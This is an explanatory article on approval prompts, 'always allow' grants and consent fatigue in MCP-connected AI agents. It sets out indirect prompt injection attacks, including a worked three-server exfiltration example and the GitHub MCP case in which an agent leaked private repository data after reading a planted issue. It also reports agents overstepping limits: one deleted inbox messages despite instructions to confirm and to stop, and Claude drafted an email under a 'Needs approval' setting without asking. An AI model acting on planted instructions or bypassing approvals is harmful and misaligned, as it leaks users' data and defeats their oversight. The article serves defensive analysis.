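# Approval prompts, "always allow" settings and consent fatigue in AI agents connected to several servers

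## What is an approval prompt, and what is it meant to stop?

An approval prompt is a dialog in which an AI application asks its user to allow or deny one action before an AI agent carries it out. An AI agent is a language model that an application runs in a loop. The model picks an action, the application performs it and returns the result, and the model picks the next one. The actions can be as minor as a file search or as serious as a payment. Claude Desktop (Anthropic's chat application), Cursor (a code editor built around AI) and VS Code (Microsoft's code editor) can all show approval prompts.

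Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic announced in 2024. *MCPサーバがスキルも提供する「Skills over MCP」 ClaudeとClaude Codeで何ができる？* (ITmedia, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures of more than 700 million monthly downloads of the MCP software libraries in November 2026 and more than 10,000 connectors for Claude alone. More connections mean more actions to approve, and people who answer the same question many times a day tend to answer it with less care. Researchers call this consent fatigue, though vendors mostly use the term approval fatigue.

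### Clients, servers and tool calls

The client is the application the user works in. It runs the agent, shows the prompts and connects to servers, which are programs that each offer a set of tools. One server might offer tools for email, another for files and another for an issue tracker (a shared list of bug reports and requests). The specification uses different terms. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls the application the "host" and uses "client" for a connector inside it that connects to a single server.

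After connecting, the application asks each server for its list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a schema of the inputs the tool accepts and usually a plain-language description. The application passes these to the model. When the model picks a tool, the application sends the server a tool call, which consists mainly of the tool's name and its arguments. The sample call in Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the current revision, names the tool `search` and gives it one argument, the query "otters". The server runs the tool and returns a result, often plain text, which the application adds to the conversation.

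A read tool, such as a search or a file viewer, brings data into the conversation. A write tool changes something or sends data out, for example by deleting a file, editing a ticket or sending an email. The two categories overlap because a read call also sends its arguments to a server, so a search query can carry a private detail out of the conversation.

Under the architecture, each server receives only what it needs for its own work and cannot access the others. The application keeps the full conversation and combines the material from all the servers. But the model reads the user's request, the tool descriptions and the output of every connected server as one text, so a stranger's bug report can appear a few lines from a page of a private contract.

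### Indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection exploits that shared text. An attacker plants instructions in content that an agent is likely to read, such as a web page, an email or a calendar entry, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026), in a March blog post on tool annotations, explain that language models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's. They use the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that allow data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. If an agent meets all three, an attacker who controls one piece of the content can make it send out private data. Researchers have demonstrated this with a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool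 that runs code on the user's machine. MCP makes the combination easy to assemble because users routinely connect several servers in one session, though it did not create the underlying weakness. The maintainers conclude that risk is a property of the session and not of any single server.

The defence is often a dialog before a write action, partly because the attack is hard to stop elsewhere. The model cannot reliably filter out the planted text. The email server receives a well-formed request to send a message and has no information about what led to it. Reads are too frequent, and usually too harmless, for a client to interrupt the user each time. A dialog before a write action appears when something is about to change or leave, which is the last moment when a refusal helps. A private document that has entered the conversation has not yet reached the attacker, but the user cannot count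 on recalling an email once it is sent.

The check also has to be in the client's code, outside the conversation, so that the call cannot run until the user answers. An instruction in the conversation is only text, which the model may not follow. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Approval prompts are also meant to stop agents that, as in this case, go beyond what the user asked for without any attacker involved. Besides approval of each action, Yan describes two other arrangements in use, automated review by a model and rules that users write in advance.

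Approving an action is different from connecting an account. A user who links a mailbox to an AI application gives it an access token, a credential that authorizes every later request. Google argued on 25 November 2026 that such a token is no longer enough. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods*, Google said it built its older interfaces for applications that work at a human pace, where a valid token implied that the user wanted the action. Agents act on their own and at machine speed, so Google built human confirmation of sensitive actions into its new MCP servers for Gmail, Drive and its other office services.

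### What the specification requires

The current MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, recommends human approval of tool calls but does not require it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a "human in the loop" SHOULD always be able to refuse a tool call. Applications SHOULD also show which tools the model can reach, signal when a tool runs, and present confirmation prompts. A list of security measures adds that clients SHOULD ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, a term it does not define, and SHOULD show the user a tool's inputs before sending the call, to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration". The maintainers' roadmap of 16 November, Model Context Protocol (2026), sets 30 March 2027 as the target for the next revision.

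In technical standards of this kind, a capitalized SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason, unlike MUST, which marks an absolute requirement. A client that never shows a prompt can therefore still conform. The same document also lets developers choose any pattern of interaction with the user.

On the specification's overview page, in the draft for the July revision, Model Context Protocol's maintainers used firmer wording. They wrote that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", and that users must understand the operations to which they consent. But this "must" is in lower case, and under the page's own rules such words are binding only in capitals. The maintainers also concede there that MCP cannot enforce these principles at the protocol level. On a strict reading, client makers may therefore choose whether to follow the principle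 of consent before every call.

The text is stricter about annotations, the labels that a server can attach to its tools to describe their behaviour. They entered the specification in March 2025, and two of them bear directly on prompts:

- The read-only hint is true if the tool does not modify its environment. The default is false.
- The destructive hint applies to tools that do modify something, and is true if the change may destroy and not merely add. The default is true.

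So a client that follows the defaults treats an unlabelled tool as one that can change data, possibly destructively. Another hint, open-world, marks tools that deal with outside parties, and it also defaults to the cautious value. Model Context Protocol's maintainers reported in March 2026 that the most common use of annotations was to decide when to prompt. For example, a client might run a trusted server's read-only tool without asking but ask for approval before running a destructive one.

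Clients, however, MUST consider annotations untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because the developer of a malicious server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of MCP, asked how a client could use a flag that it could not trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers altogether. Under the resulting compromise, every annotation is a hint and each client decides how much weight to give it. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the official C# library's documentation, says that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers, which is closer to Hosmer's position.

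The binding rule depends on which servers count as trusted, and this weakens it considerably. The maintainers observed in the March post that most clients treat a server as trusted once the user has installed it, so its labels tend to count. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol's contributors still listed how annotations should interact with trust, security and human approval as an open question.

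Even if developers label their tools honestly, a client may not prompt the user before a tool sends out a private file. The maintainers advise server developers to set the destructive hint to false for operations that only add something. A careful developer could reasonably apply that to a tool that sends email, since emailing a file doesn't destroy anything. A client that prompted only before destructive tools would then let the email go without asking the user.

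### An example with three servers

Suppose a user has connected an agent to three servers. One reads issue-tracker tickets that anyone on the internet can file, one reads the user's private documents, and one sends email from the user's account. Together they supply all three parts of Willison's trifecta, although each is an ordinary server to install.

The user asks for a summary of the new tickets. One ticket contains planted instructions, addressed to any AI agent that reads it, to fetch a private document and send it to an outside address. If the agent follows them, the calls run in this order:

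| Call | Server | Kind | What the call does | Where a prompt could appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List new tickets | Issue tracker | Read | Brings in the titles of the new tickets | Before the call, unless the client runs read-only tools without asking |
| 2. Read the tickets | Issue tracker | Read | Brings in their full text, including the planted instructions | Before the call, with the same exception |
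| 3. Read a document | Files | Read | Brings in a private document | Before the call, with the same exception |
| 4. Send an email | Email | Write | Sends the document to the attacker | Before the call, and this is the last chance to refuse |

Nothing in the user's request calls for opening a private document, so the file read is the earliest visible sign of trouble. It is also the kind of call a client is most likely to allow without asking, because the file server accurately labels the tool as read-only. If the client prompts only before write tools, the first prompt the user sees after asking for a summary is a request to send an email.

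A prompt could also come from the server. Under the July revision, a server can respond to a call by requesting more input before it completes the work. ITmedia reported that Claude and Claude Code gained general support for this on 24 November 2026, with spending money and deleting data among the intended uses. The email server could hold the message until the user confirms it, but its developer would have to build that in. The conversation stays with the client, so the server would also have no information that the user wanted only a summary.

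### Three conditions for a working prompt

A prompt can stop the email only if it appears, the user reads it, and it contains the facts the user needs to decide.

The prompt may not appear because the client doesn't require approval for that kind of tool, or because the user has already given blanket approval, such as by clicking "always allow" for the send tool on an earlier day. Some clients also run with no user present to approve anything. In the November roadmap, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) noted that its authorization step, which grants access to a service, assumes a person with a browser, while the caller is increasingly an agent acting for a user who isn't present. Developers of autonomous agents often leave out confirmations because they regard them as friction. They rely instead on sandboxing, which confines the agent to an environment where its actions can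 do little harm.

People pay less attention to a repeated stimulus when nothing follows from it, an effect psychologists call habituation. If the client in the example asks before every call, the user has already approved two harmless requests about tickets when the file read comes up in a dialog that looks much the same. By showing so many prompts, a cautious client can make the user read the important one less carefully.

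An approval prompt may not give even an attentive user enough information to judge a call. Tool names are technical, as Yan points out, and do not express consequences such as spending, publishing or deletion. No central authority verifies that a tool's name and description fully describe its effects, and in March 2026 no MCP client displayed tool annotations in its approval prompts. In the email example, a client that follows the specification's advice shows the tool's name and its inputs, which are the recipient, subject and text of the message. An unfamiliar address might reveal the attack, but the user has just asked for a summary and could easily suppose that the agent is mailing it to a colleague. The user could tell that this was an attack if they knew that the idea of sending an email came from a stranger's ticket and the contents from a private file, but the call's inputs include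 neither fact.

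## What does each client ask, and what does "always allow" grant?

Clients differ in when they ask for approval, and most let the user turn the prompt off permanently with a button or setting labelled "always allow", "don't ask again" or something similar.

The permission that each of these labels grants can cover one tool or every tool on a server, with only the arguments shown in the dialog or with any arguments. It can last for one chat, for one project or until the user revokes it. For a tool from an MCP server, the permission usually covers any arguments, so a user who clicks "always allow" on an email to a colleague also approves every later email, to anyone and with any content.

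### Six clients compared

Vendors change these settings often, so each row in the table below has its own date. The first row follows help pages from Anthropic, which calls a connected server a connector. The second follows the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the VS Code row follows Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. The evidence for the other clients is less official. Dhaval_Shewale described Cursor's two options in *Per-chat session approval for MCP tools*, a post on Cursor's forum, and a reply confirmed them. Michael and Roesner (2026) tested ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, by hand in late May and early June for *How Agents Ask for Permission*.

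| Client and date | Default | Choices | What a blanket approval covers | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop and claude.ai, 2 December 2026 | A model reviewer in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans, under a rollout planned for late October | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" | One tool or a category such as write tools; any arguments; every chat | Change the setting or disconnect the service |
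| Claude Code, 24 November 2026 | A model reviewer in interactive terminal and VS Code sessions | In Manual mode, approve once or, on some prompts, "don't ask again"; also written allow, ask and deny rules | Whatever the rule names, from one exact command to any shell command | Remove the rule or add a deny rule |
| Cursor, 30 April 2026 | Asks before each MCP tool call | "Run" or "Allowlist MCP Tool" | One tool; any arguments; every chat | Take the tool off the allowlist |
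| VS Code, 18 November 2026 | Asks unless a saved approval or a built-in rule applies | Once, this session or always, depending on the tool | For MCP, one tool or a whole server; for other actions, a command, site, file or folder | Clear all saved approvals with one command, or edit them singly |
| ChatGPT chat mode, May to June 2026 | Asks before every action that needs permission | Allow or deny each action | No blanket approval on offer | Nothing to revoke |
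| Codex, May to June and 18 November 2026 | Asks before using the internet or leaving the project folder | Default Permissions, Auto-Review or Full Access | All tools in the session | Switch back at any time |

The default in the first row is the newest. On 22 October, Anthropic announced in an update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that a model reviewer would start handling approvals in most Claude apps the following week, an arrangement it calls auto mode.

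A user who has set a tool to "Needs approval" may still see no prompt. *Claude*, a note by the developer Hartherz on read-only connectors, says that auto mode treats "Needs approval" as permission. Anthropic documents two exceptions for Claude Code, which still prompts the user in auto mode if an organization has set a connector tool to ask or the user has written an ask rule.

### What a single grant covers

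Some approvals in VS Code can be quite narrow. A user can approve an exact terminal command or a prefix, so approving `npm run build` does not approve unrelated commands. Approval to fetch a web page covers the site shown in the dialog but not its subdomains. Reading and editing a file need separate approvals. Approval for a "folder" can be wider than it sounds, because it covers the whole code repository around the file if there is one.

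VS Code can do this because it can parse a command, web address or file path and compare it with a saved rule. It can't interpret the inputs to a third party's tool in the same way, since a field called "target" might hold a person, a folder or a bank account. So Microsoft documents broader approvals for MCP. The user opens a list of servers and ticks a box for one tool, or a box at the top for all of a server's tools.

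An organization can set a particular tool to require manual approval every time, which removes the "always" option from that tool's dialog.

Users can also grant broad approval without seeing the inputs to the tool call that triggered the prompt. Microsoft's *Use tools with agents* tells users to expand the tool's details in the prompt, review its inputs, and then pick the one-time option. A hurried user can skip the review and pick a broader option.

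VS Code has narrowed the choice of how long an approval lasts. In December 2025, according to Microsoft's *Use tools in chat*, a user could approve a tool for the current session, the workspace (the open project) or all future uses. Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* still recommended the workspace option in May 2026 for commands that a user trusts in one project. By November 2026, Microsoft documented workspace approvals only for the Local harness, an older version of the software that runs the agent, and planned to remove that harness in February 2027. The newer Copilot harness lets a user approve a tool for the session or for all future uses.

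Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that once a user trusts a project, the MCP servers in its configuration can start without a separate trust prompt. Someone who trusts a downloaded project may therefore acquire servers they never chose. Starting a server doesn't approve its tool calls. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* treats making a tool available and approving a particular use of it as separate decisions.

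Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the option would allow, according to Anthropic's documentation from July 2026. But users can write much broader rules themselves. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a team can keep permission settings in version control, the shared record of a project's files, and distribute them to all its developers. A developer might therefore work under an allow rule that a colleague wrote.

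A blanket approval can also exclude some actions. In Claude in Chrome, a browser extension, a user can click "Always allow actions on this site". As of August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists three kinds of action that still need explicit approval: downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information into a page, and granting an authorization. The approval still covers a whole website, but the user can find and revoke it in the extension's list of approved sites. The extension also keeps a history of permissions.

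### Fetching a page and reading it

When an agent fetches a web page, the request can send private data out, and the response may contain planted instructions. VS Code's Local harness requires separate approval for each. If the site is on the user's list of trusted domains, the request needs no approval, but the response still needs to be reviewed.

For the Copilot harness, Microsoft describes only one approval, for the site named in the dialog, and no second dialog for the content. If the user picks "Always Allow Fetching", VS Code saves the permission for requests without turning on automatic approval of responses. The tool settings also keep the two permissions separate, with one box for running a tool without approval and another for adding its result to the chat without review. The two-step dialog is documented only for the harness that Microsoft is about to remove.

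The review of responses is unusual because it covers incoming text. In the three-server example, a similar check on the issue tracker would have shown the user the stranger's ticket before the model read it. The user would have had to notice the planted instructions, possibly in a long list of tickets, but they would have been easier to notice there than in the later request to send an email.

### What users ask for and what they choose

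Cursor's two options let users approve a single call or approve all future calls, with nothing in between. In a post, Dhaval_Shewale asked for a third option, "Allow for this chat", which would prompt the first time an agent used a tool in a new chat, stay quiet for the rest of that chat, and reset when the user opened another. The post's main example is tools that connect to databases, where the user wants to know what an agent is trying to access but doesn't want to click "Run" dozens of times in one conversation. The respondent mentioned a similar earlier request and promised only to keep the idea in mind.

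ChatGPT users had the opposite complaint. In *Feature Request*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a developer wrote that having to confirm every call made MCP connectors unusable for continuous work such as database queries. The developer wanted an "always allow" setting for individual connectors that ChatGPT would remember across conversations, with manual confirmation still the default. A later poster on the Business plan called it a "deal-breaker" that ChatGPT prompted for every call and described a query tool as a write tool, although the server had labelled it read-only. If that is right, ChatGPT was disregarding the server's annotation, which the MCP specification allows.

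Forum posts come from people annoyed enough to write them, so they cannot show how common either wish is. They do show that users object to both extremes, and that a client without a middle option pushes people towards the permanent one. Companies that offer servers sometimes encourage the permanent option too. In November 2025, Audiense had a help page for its Claude connector, which gives access to its reports. The page acknowledged that the prompts were a safety feature, but said they could become annoying and gave steps for switching to "Always allow", although the prompts were there to check Audiense's own tool.

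Anthropic has published figures on what users of Claude Code's command-line version actually chose. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users had written an allow rule for the shell, the program through which the agent runs commands on the user's computer. The same data show how broad these rules were:

- 5% allowed any shell command.
- Another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which run whatever program they receive.

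A rule that allows every command beginning with `python` lets the agent write and run a script that deletes or uploads files, even though the rule names only one program. Anthropic therefore treats such interpreter rules as essentially equivalent to allowing everything. If both percentages refer to all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who had written a shell rule had written one that allowed almost anything. The share of users with a rule was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

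Anthropic also reported that 62% of users had either used bypass mode, which turns off nearly all prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure is weak evidence of how people usually work, because a single click is enough to be counted. The share of interactive sessions that began in bypass mode, 25%, is better evidence.

All of these figures concern shell commands and bypass mode, not MCP tools, and they describe people using a coding agent in a terminal. Someone who connects a calendar to a chat app may behave differently. Anthropic also published the figures to support its decision to make auto mode the default, though it would have had little reason to invent evidence that its own prompts worked badly. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends the rules that would allow arbitrary code and restores them when the user switches to another mode.

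### A walkthrough of five agents

Michael and Roesner tested whether agents followed the settings their users chose. They examined the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's desktop agent for work with files), ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode (in which the model operates a remote browser) and Codex. They set up a clean environment and a dedicated account for each agent. They gave the two chatbots access to a Gmail account and the two desktop agents access to a folder. They then assigned tasks that the permissions should allow, such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated them in a new session under each available setting. Finally, they revoked the access and checked whether the agent had lost it.

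The researchers chose Claude's "Needs approval" setting for the tool that creates Gmail drafts and asked for a draft. Claude created one without showing a prompt. In the browser's log, the application had tagged the tool call as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. They concluded that Claude sometimes uses a model reviewer under this setting without telling the user, and that users could turn this off only by removing access to the tool.

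The log is good evidence that no approval was required, but it doesn't show what made that decision, and a model's explanation of its own behaviour is not reliable. A fixed rule exempting drafts would have looked the same from outside. Either way, the setting didn't work as labelled. Michael and Roesner reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

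The immediate harm was small, since the researchers had asked for the draft and nobody sent it. The same gap would be more serious for a tool that can send email. Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* reported in August that Claude had become able to do this, and recommended setting the connector to ask for approval every time.

Anthropic may since have closed the gap. Its help page of 2 December links to instructions for making Claude always ask before it uses a particular connector tool, in both chat and Cowork. Michael and Roesner could not find this control in the summer. Someone would have to repeat their test to find out whether it stops the unprompted drafts. A user who relies on "Needs approval" alone would also have to know that a separate instruction exists.

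Once a user had given Cowork permission to read or delete files in a folder, they could not revoke it. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones stayed in the app's history and kept it, so reopening one gave Cowork access again. Cowork's warning had suggested otherwise. The only ways Michael and Roesner found to end the access were to use the operating system's controls, where it had any, or to uninstall the app. It is unclear whether Anthropic has changed this since.

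ChatGPT gave the same account much less protection in agent mode than in chat mode. In chat mode it asked before every action that needed permission, and the researchers found no way to turn this off. In agent mode they found no permissions to set, and ChatGPT freely did things that would have needed approval in chat mode, such as opening Gmail. A user used to the prompts in chat mode could reasonably expect them in agent mode too.

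Codex was clearer because its model reviewer had its own visible setting, which was off by default and which the user could disable at any time. But the setting applied to every tool in the session, so a user could not let the reviewer handle file edits while personally approving anything that went to the internet.

Michael and Roesner criticise these products in general for making users choose between constant prompts and a model reviewer that they can barely see or control. They could examine closed products only from the outside. Such products also change quickly, so the findings describe early summer 2026. In the vendors' favour, they found that most of the commercial agents let users change their permissions over time, while only six of the 21 research systems in their survey clearly did.

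### How separate grants combine

Even if every setting worked as labelled, the user would still approve tools one at a time, while an attack like the one in the example uses several together. It is reasonable to allow a tool that reads tickets, and also one that sends email. But if the user allows both, text in a ticket can lead the agent to send an email without asking first.

The number of such combinations grows much faster than the number of grants. Suppose a user connects *n* servers, each with *r* read tools and *w* write tools. To count the paths from a read on one server to a write on a different one, pick the server to read from (*n* ways), then the server to write to (*n* − 1 ways), and then one read tool and one write tool (*r* × *w* ways). This gives

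paths = *n*(*n* − 1)*rw*

while the number of grants is only *n*(*r* + *w*). With 6 read tools and 4 write tools on each server, the totals are:

| Servers | Grants, one for each tool | Read-then-write paths across servers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 48 |
| 3 | 30 | 144 |
| 4 | 40 | 288 |

The fourth server adds 10 grants, as the third did, but it doubles the number of paths. A user who installs it will probably consider whether to trust that server. But the 144 new paths also run between it and the three existing servers, so the user's old approvals now allow things they did not allow before.

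No dialog displayed any of these paths. Each prompt covered one tool, and the user may have answered the 30 prompts weeks apart, in unrelated conversations. The server that reads public tickets may not have been connected when the user allowed the email tool. With a box that approves a whole server, the user would have opened the same 144 paths in three decisions.

The formula doesn't count paths that begin and end on the same server, such as reading one email and sending another, which add 72 with three servers. It also covers only two-step paths, while the attack in the example runs through all three servers. Three servers of this size have 864 paths made of two reads and then a write, each on a different server. Read calls can also carry data out, so some of them should also be counted as writes.

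However, a path is only a possibility, and most paths are harmless. Many are the reason people connect several servers, such as reading a ticket and then emailing a colleague about it. The count of paths measures how much the grants allow, not how likely an attack is.

Users can reduce the number of paths by connecting fewer services at once. In Claude, they can switch individual services on or off for each conversation, and turning off one of the three servers cuts the number of paths from 144 to 48. The default setting for loading connectors gives weaker protection. According to Anthropic's *Manage Claude’s tool access* (2026), Claude decides which connectors to load based on what the user is working on, mainly to save space in the conversation. This may keep an irrelevant email server out of a session about tickets. But the same model that reads the tickets decides what to load, so planted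 text that mentions email could lead it to load the email server.

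## Why does a prompt not show which earlier tool output led to the action?

A prompt can only show what the client has on record about a call. The client has the tool's name, the arguments and a log of everything that came before, but no record of why the model made the call. If an agent asks to send an email after reading twenty tickets, the log contains all twenty but doesn't show which of them, if any, led to the email.

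### What a tool call leaves out

A language model writes a tool call the way it writes a sentence, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each token from the whole conversation so far. Any of that text can affect which tool the model chooses or what arguments it passes, and several passages usually do so at once. The finished call doesn't show which passages influenced it, and clients have no practical way to work that out from the model's internal calculations.

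When a client passes a ticket to the model, it labels the text as tool output and the request as coming from the user. But the tool call that the model then produces has no label tying it to the request or the ticket.

The maintainers of MCP could add a field for the cause of a tool call. If the client filled it in, it could list only the outputs that preceded the call, some of which may not have affected it. If the model filled it in, the user would get the model's own account of its behaviour.

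The agent's account of its reasons is least useful during an attack. An agent that has followed planted instructions explains its actions from a conversation that still contains those instructions. An attacker can add a cover story to the ticket, for example that company policy requires a copy of the contract with every bug report. If the user asks why the agent wants to send the contract, the agent may cite that policy. The system in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) therefore records the agent's calls and their effects as evidence and ignores the agent's description of them.

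### Copied data and planted instructions

An earlier tool output can affect a call in two ways. Its contents can end up in the arguments, as when text from a contract is copied into an email. It can also change which action the model picks, as when an instruction in a ticket leads the agent to send an email. Software can track copied data fairly well with ordinary bookkeeping, but the effect of an instruction is much harder to trace because none of the instruction's words have to appear in the call.

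The client holds every tool result, so the simplest way to trace a new call to an earlier output is to search those results for the values in the call. If the recipient's address appears in a ticket but not in the user's request, the client can show this in the prompt. The search fails when the model rewords, translates or summarises a passage, and an attacker can make it fail by telling the agent to encode the text first.

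Hossain and colleagues use lineage instead, which means that software keeps a list of sources for every file and message. When an agent writes a new item *z′* from the inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the new item inherits all of their sources:

L(*z′*) ⊇ L(*z*₁) ∪ L(*z*₂) ∪ … ∪ L(*z*ₖ)

Here L(*z*) is the set of sources of *z*. If an agent builds a spreadsheet from raw invoices and a blank template, the invoices count as a source of the spreadsheet, even if the agent has renamed and reformatted everything. The rule keeps a source on the list even when none of its content reached the new file, so that the software never silently drops a sensitive one.

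Strict lineage works well when a program makes a file from a few known inputs. But when the model writes the text, its input is the whole conversation, so applying the rule literally would make everything the agent has read a source of everything it writes afterwards. Once the agent had opened a private contract, even an email that read "Thanks, received" would count as derived from it. Text search finds too few links, but strict lineage finds so many that every outgoing email could carry a warning about private data, and users would have little reason to read it.

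Neither method captures the effect of an instruction. Hossain and colleagues store three kinds of link: one item derives from another, one item is a copy of another, or someone has gained access to an item. None of these connects a planted instruction to the action it caused. For instance, if a ticket contained an instruction to delete the oldest backup, the resulting call could consist of a delete tool and the backup's number, which the agent had looked up in a genuine list.

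A client could in principle look for the cause by running the agent again without one of the tickets. If the agent no longer tried to send the email, that ticket was probably responsible. The last call of a 12-step task follows 11 earlier outputs, so testing each one takes 11 reruns. This can still miss the cause, because an attacker could file the same instructions in two tickets, and removing either one would leave the other. Testing every combination of the 11 outputs would take 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 reruns. Models also vary from run to run, so the client would need to repeat each test while the user waited at a dialog. Removing all the tickets at once would avoid most of these reruns, but it would show only that some ticket mattered.

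Even a prompt that showed exactly which tool output led to a call would not give the user enough information to decide whether to approve it. People use agents because they want them to act on what they read. If a user asks an agent to work through the bug reports and fix what it can, every fix is prompted by text that a stranger wrote. An attack works in the same way, except that the user would not have wanted the agent to treat that text as an instruction. A useful prompt would therefore have to show both the cause of the call and the user's request.

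### Local and cumulative violations

In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues proposed dividing harmful calls into two kinds, according to what a reviewer needs to know to recognise them. They assume the user gives the agent a task and a policy that sets out which resources and recipients the agent may use, what it may do with the data, and which outcomes the user forbids. A local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is evident from the call and its arguments. A reviewer can recognise a cumulative violation only by relating the call to earlier steps or to the origin of the data.

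Their main example is an accounting task. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note that contains planted instructions and copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user has already allowed the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. A prompt that shows all of this gives the user no reason to refuse, even though the file contains data the user told the agent not to send.

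The restriction "summary totals only" concerns how the agent made the file, and the call contains nothing about that. Highlighting the recipient in the prompt wouldn't help, because the recipient is correct. Hossain and colleagues relate the problem to contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy. She argues that whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on its context, so knowing the data and the recipient isn't enough to judge it.

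Lineage can identify the forbidden file if the software records both the sources of each file and the operation that produced it. Sources alone are not enough because the file the user wanted also derives from the raw rows, which the agent has to add up to get the totals. Recording the operation lets the software distinguish a sum from a copy.

Even then, it could not identify the vendor's note as the reason the agent copied the rows. The user doesn't need that information for this decision, since the raw rows in the file are reason enough to refuse. But the note stays in the conversation after the refusal and can affect the next call too. A user who knew about the note might end the session, while one who knew only about the rows might ask the agent to try again.

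Whether a violation is local or cumulative also depends on the tool and the policy. The email tool receives `report.csv` as a file name. If it instead took the rows as text in the message body, the dialog could display them, and the violation would be local for any user who read them. It would also be local if the user had set a stricter policy forbidding all emails during the task, because the tool's name alone would reveal the violation.

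A dialog with all the relevant history could still fail, because the action that runs can differ from the action that the user saw.

### The prompts in the three-server example

A client that asks before every call would show four prompts during the attack on the user who has connected ticket, document and email servers. The table applies to a client whose prompts each display the tool's name and all its inputs, as the MCP specification recommends.

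| Prompt | What the user sees | What the user would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List new tickets | The listing tool and a filter for new tickets | Nothing more, because the call follows from the request |
| 2. Read the tickets | The reading tool and some ticket numbers | That anyone on the internet can write these tickets, and that one contains instructions for agents |
| 3. Read a document | The file tool and the path of a private document | That the user asked only for a summary of tickets, and that text in a ticket led to this call |
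| 4. Send an email | The email tool, an address, a subject, and either the message text or the name of an attachment | That the address and the idea of sending an email came from a ticket, and the contents from a private document |

The second prompt appears before the client has received the text of the tickets, so the prompt cannot show any planted instructions. The client could warn that strangers can write to this server, but that warning would apply every time the user reads tickets.

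At the third prompt, the client could show the user's request next to the document's path. The client already has the request, so it could do this without knowing which tool output led to the action, and the user could fairly easily see the mismatch. The user might still approve, because agents often open related files to understand what they have read, and a ticket about a billing error could be a good reason to open a document about billing. The prompt would look the same whether the agent was looking for background or following the attacker's instructions.

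Copied data is most revealing at the fourth prompt. A text search would find the address in a stranger's ticket and the wording of the message in a private document. Those two matches are almost enough to describe the attack, even without any record of the instructions. But the same matches would appear if the user had asked the agent to answer a customer's ticket with a page from an internal manual.

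An attacker can also get the document without giving the agent an address to send it to. The planted text could tell the agent to post the document as a comment on the ticket, where the attacker can read it and where the agent has reason to write. Demonstrations against the GitHub and Supabase servers leaked private data in similar ways.

### Private repositories on GitHub

GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories, and anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public one. *GitHub MCP Exploited*, published by the Zurich security company Invariant Labs on 26 May 2025, describes an attack that began with such an issue. The researchers connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's official MCP server, using an account that owned a public repository for a Pacman game and several private ones. They filed an issue with planted instructions on the public repository, then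 asked the agent to look at the open issues, as a user might.

The agent, which ran on the then-new Claude 4 Opus, followed the instructions. It fetched data from the private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed change to a project's files) on the public one. Anyone could then read about the user's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America. The attack needed only one server, because the GitHub server supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

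At the time, Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each tool call by default. Invariant Labs wrote that many users had already chosen "Always Allow" and stopped monitoring the agent's actions, but gave no figures. It also did not say which calls in the demonstration were confirmed by hand and which were approved in advance, or what the dialogs showed. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that a model of that period would follow the planted text, but it is no evidence of how a person who read the prompts would have responded.

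DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* says developers can avoid the attack if they check each action carefully before approving it. That is plausible here because the tools that act on a repository take its name and owner as arguments. A dialog that displayed them would have shown the name of a private repository just after the user had asked about a public one. The agent also had to pass the leaked text to the server as an argument. Much of this attack was therefore a local violation, in the terms Hossain and colleagues later proposed, and an attentive user could have refused the calls without knowing that an issue had caused them.

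According to Invariant Labs, the GitHub server's code was not at fault, so GitHub could not solve the problem by patching it. The company reported no change on GitHub's side. It recommended limiting the agent to the repositories it needs and published a rule for its security product, Guardrails, that allows only one repository per session. The rule raises an alarm if two calls act on repositories with different names or owners.

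The rule needs a log of calls but no information about what caused them. In the demonstration, it would have caught the attack at the first call to a private repository, if the agent had already read the issue on the public one. But it makes the agent less useful, since a developer could no longer ask it to copy a fix from one project to another. It also covers only repository tools. If the user had also connected an email server, the agent could have read a private repository and emailed its contents without breaking the rule, because there would have been no second repository to compare.

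### A support ticket in a Supabase database

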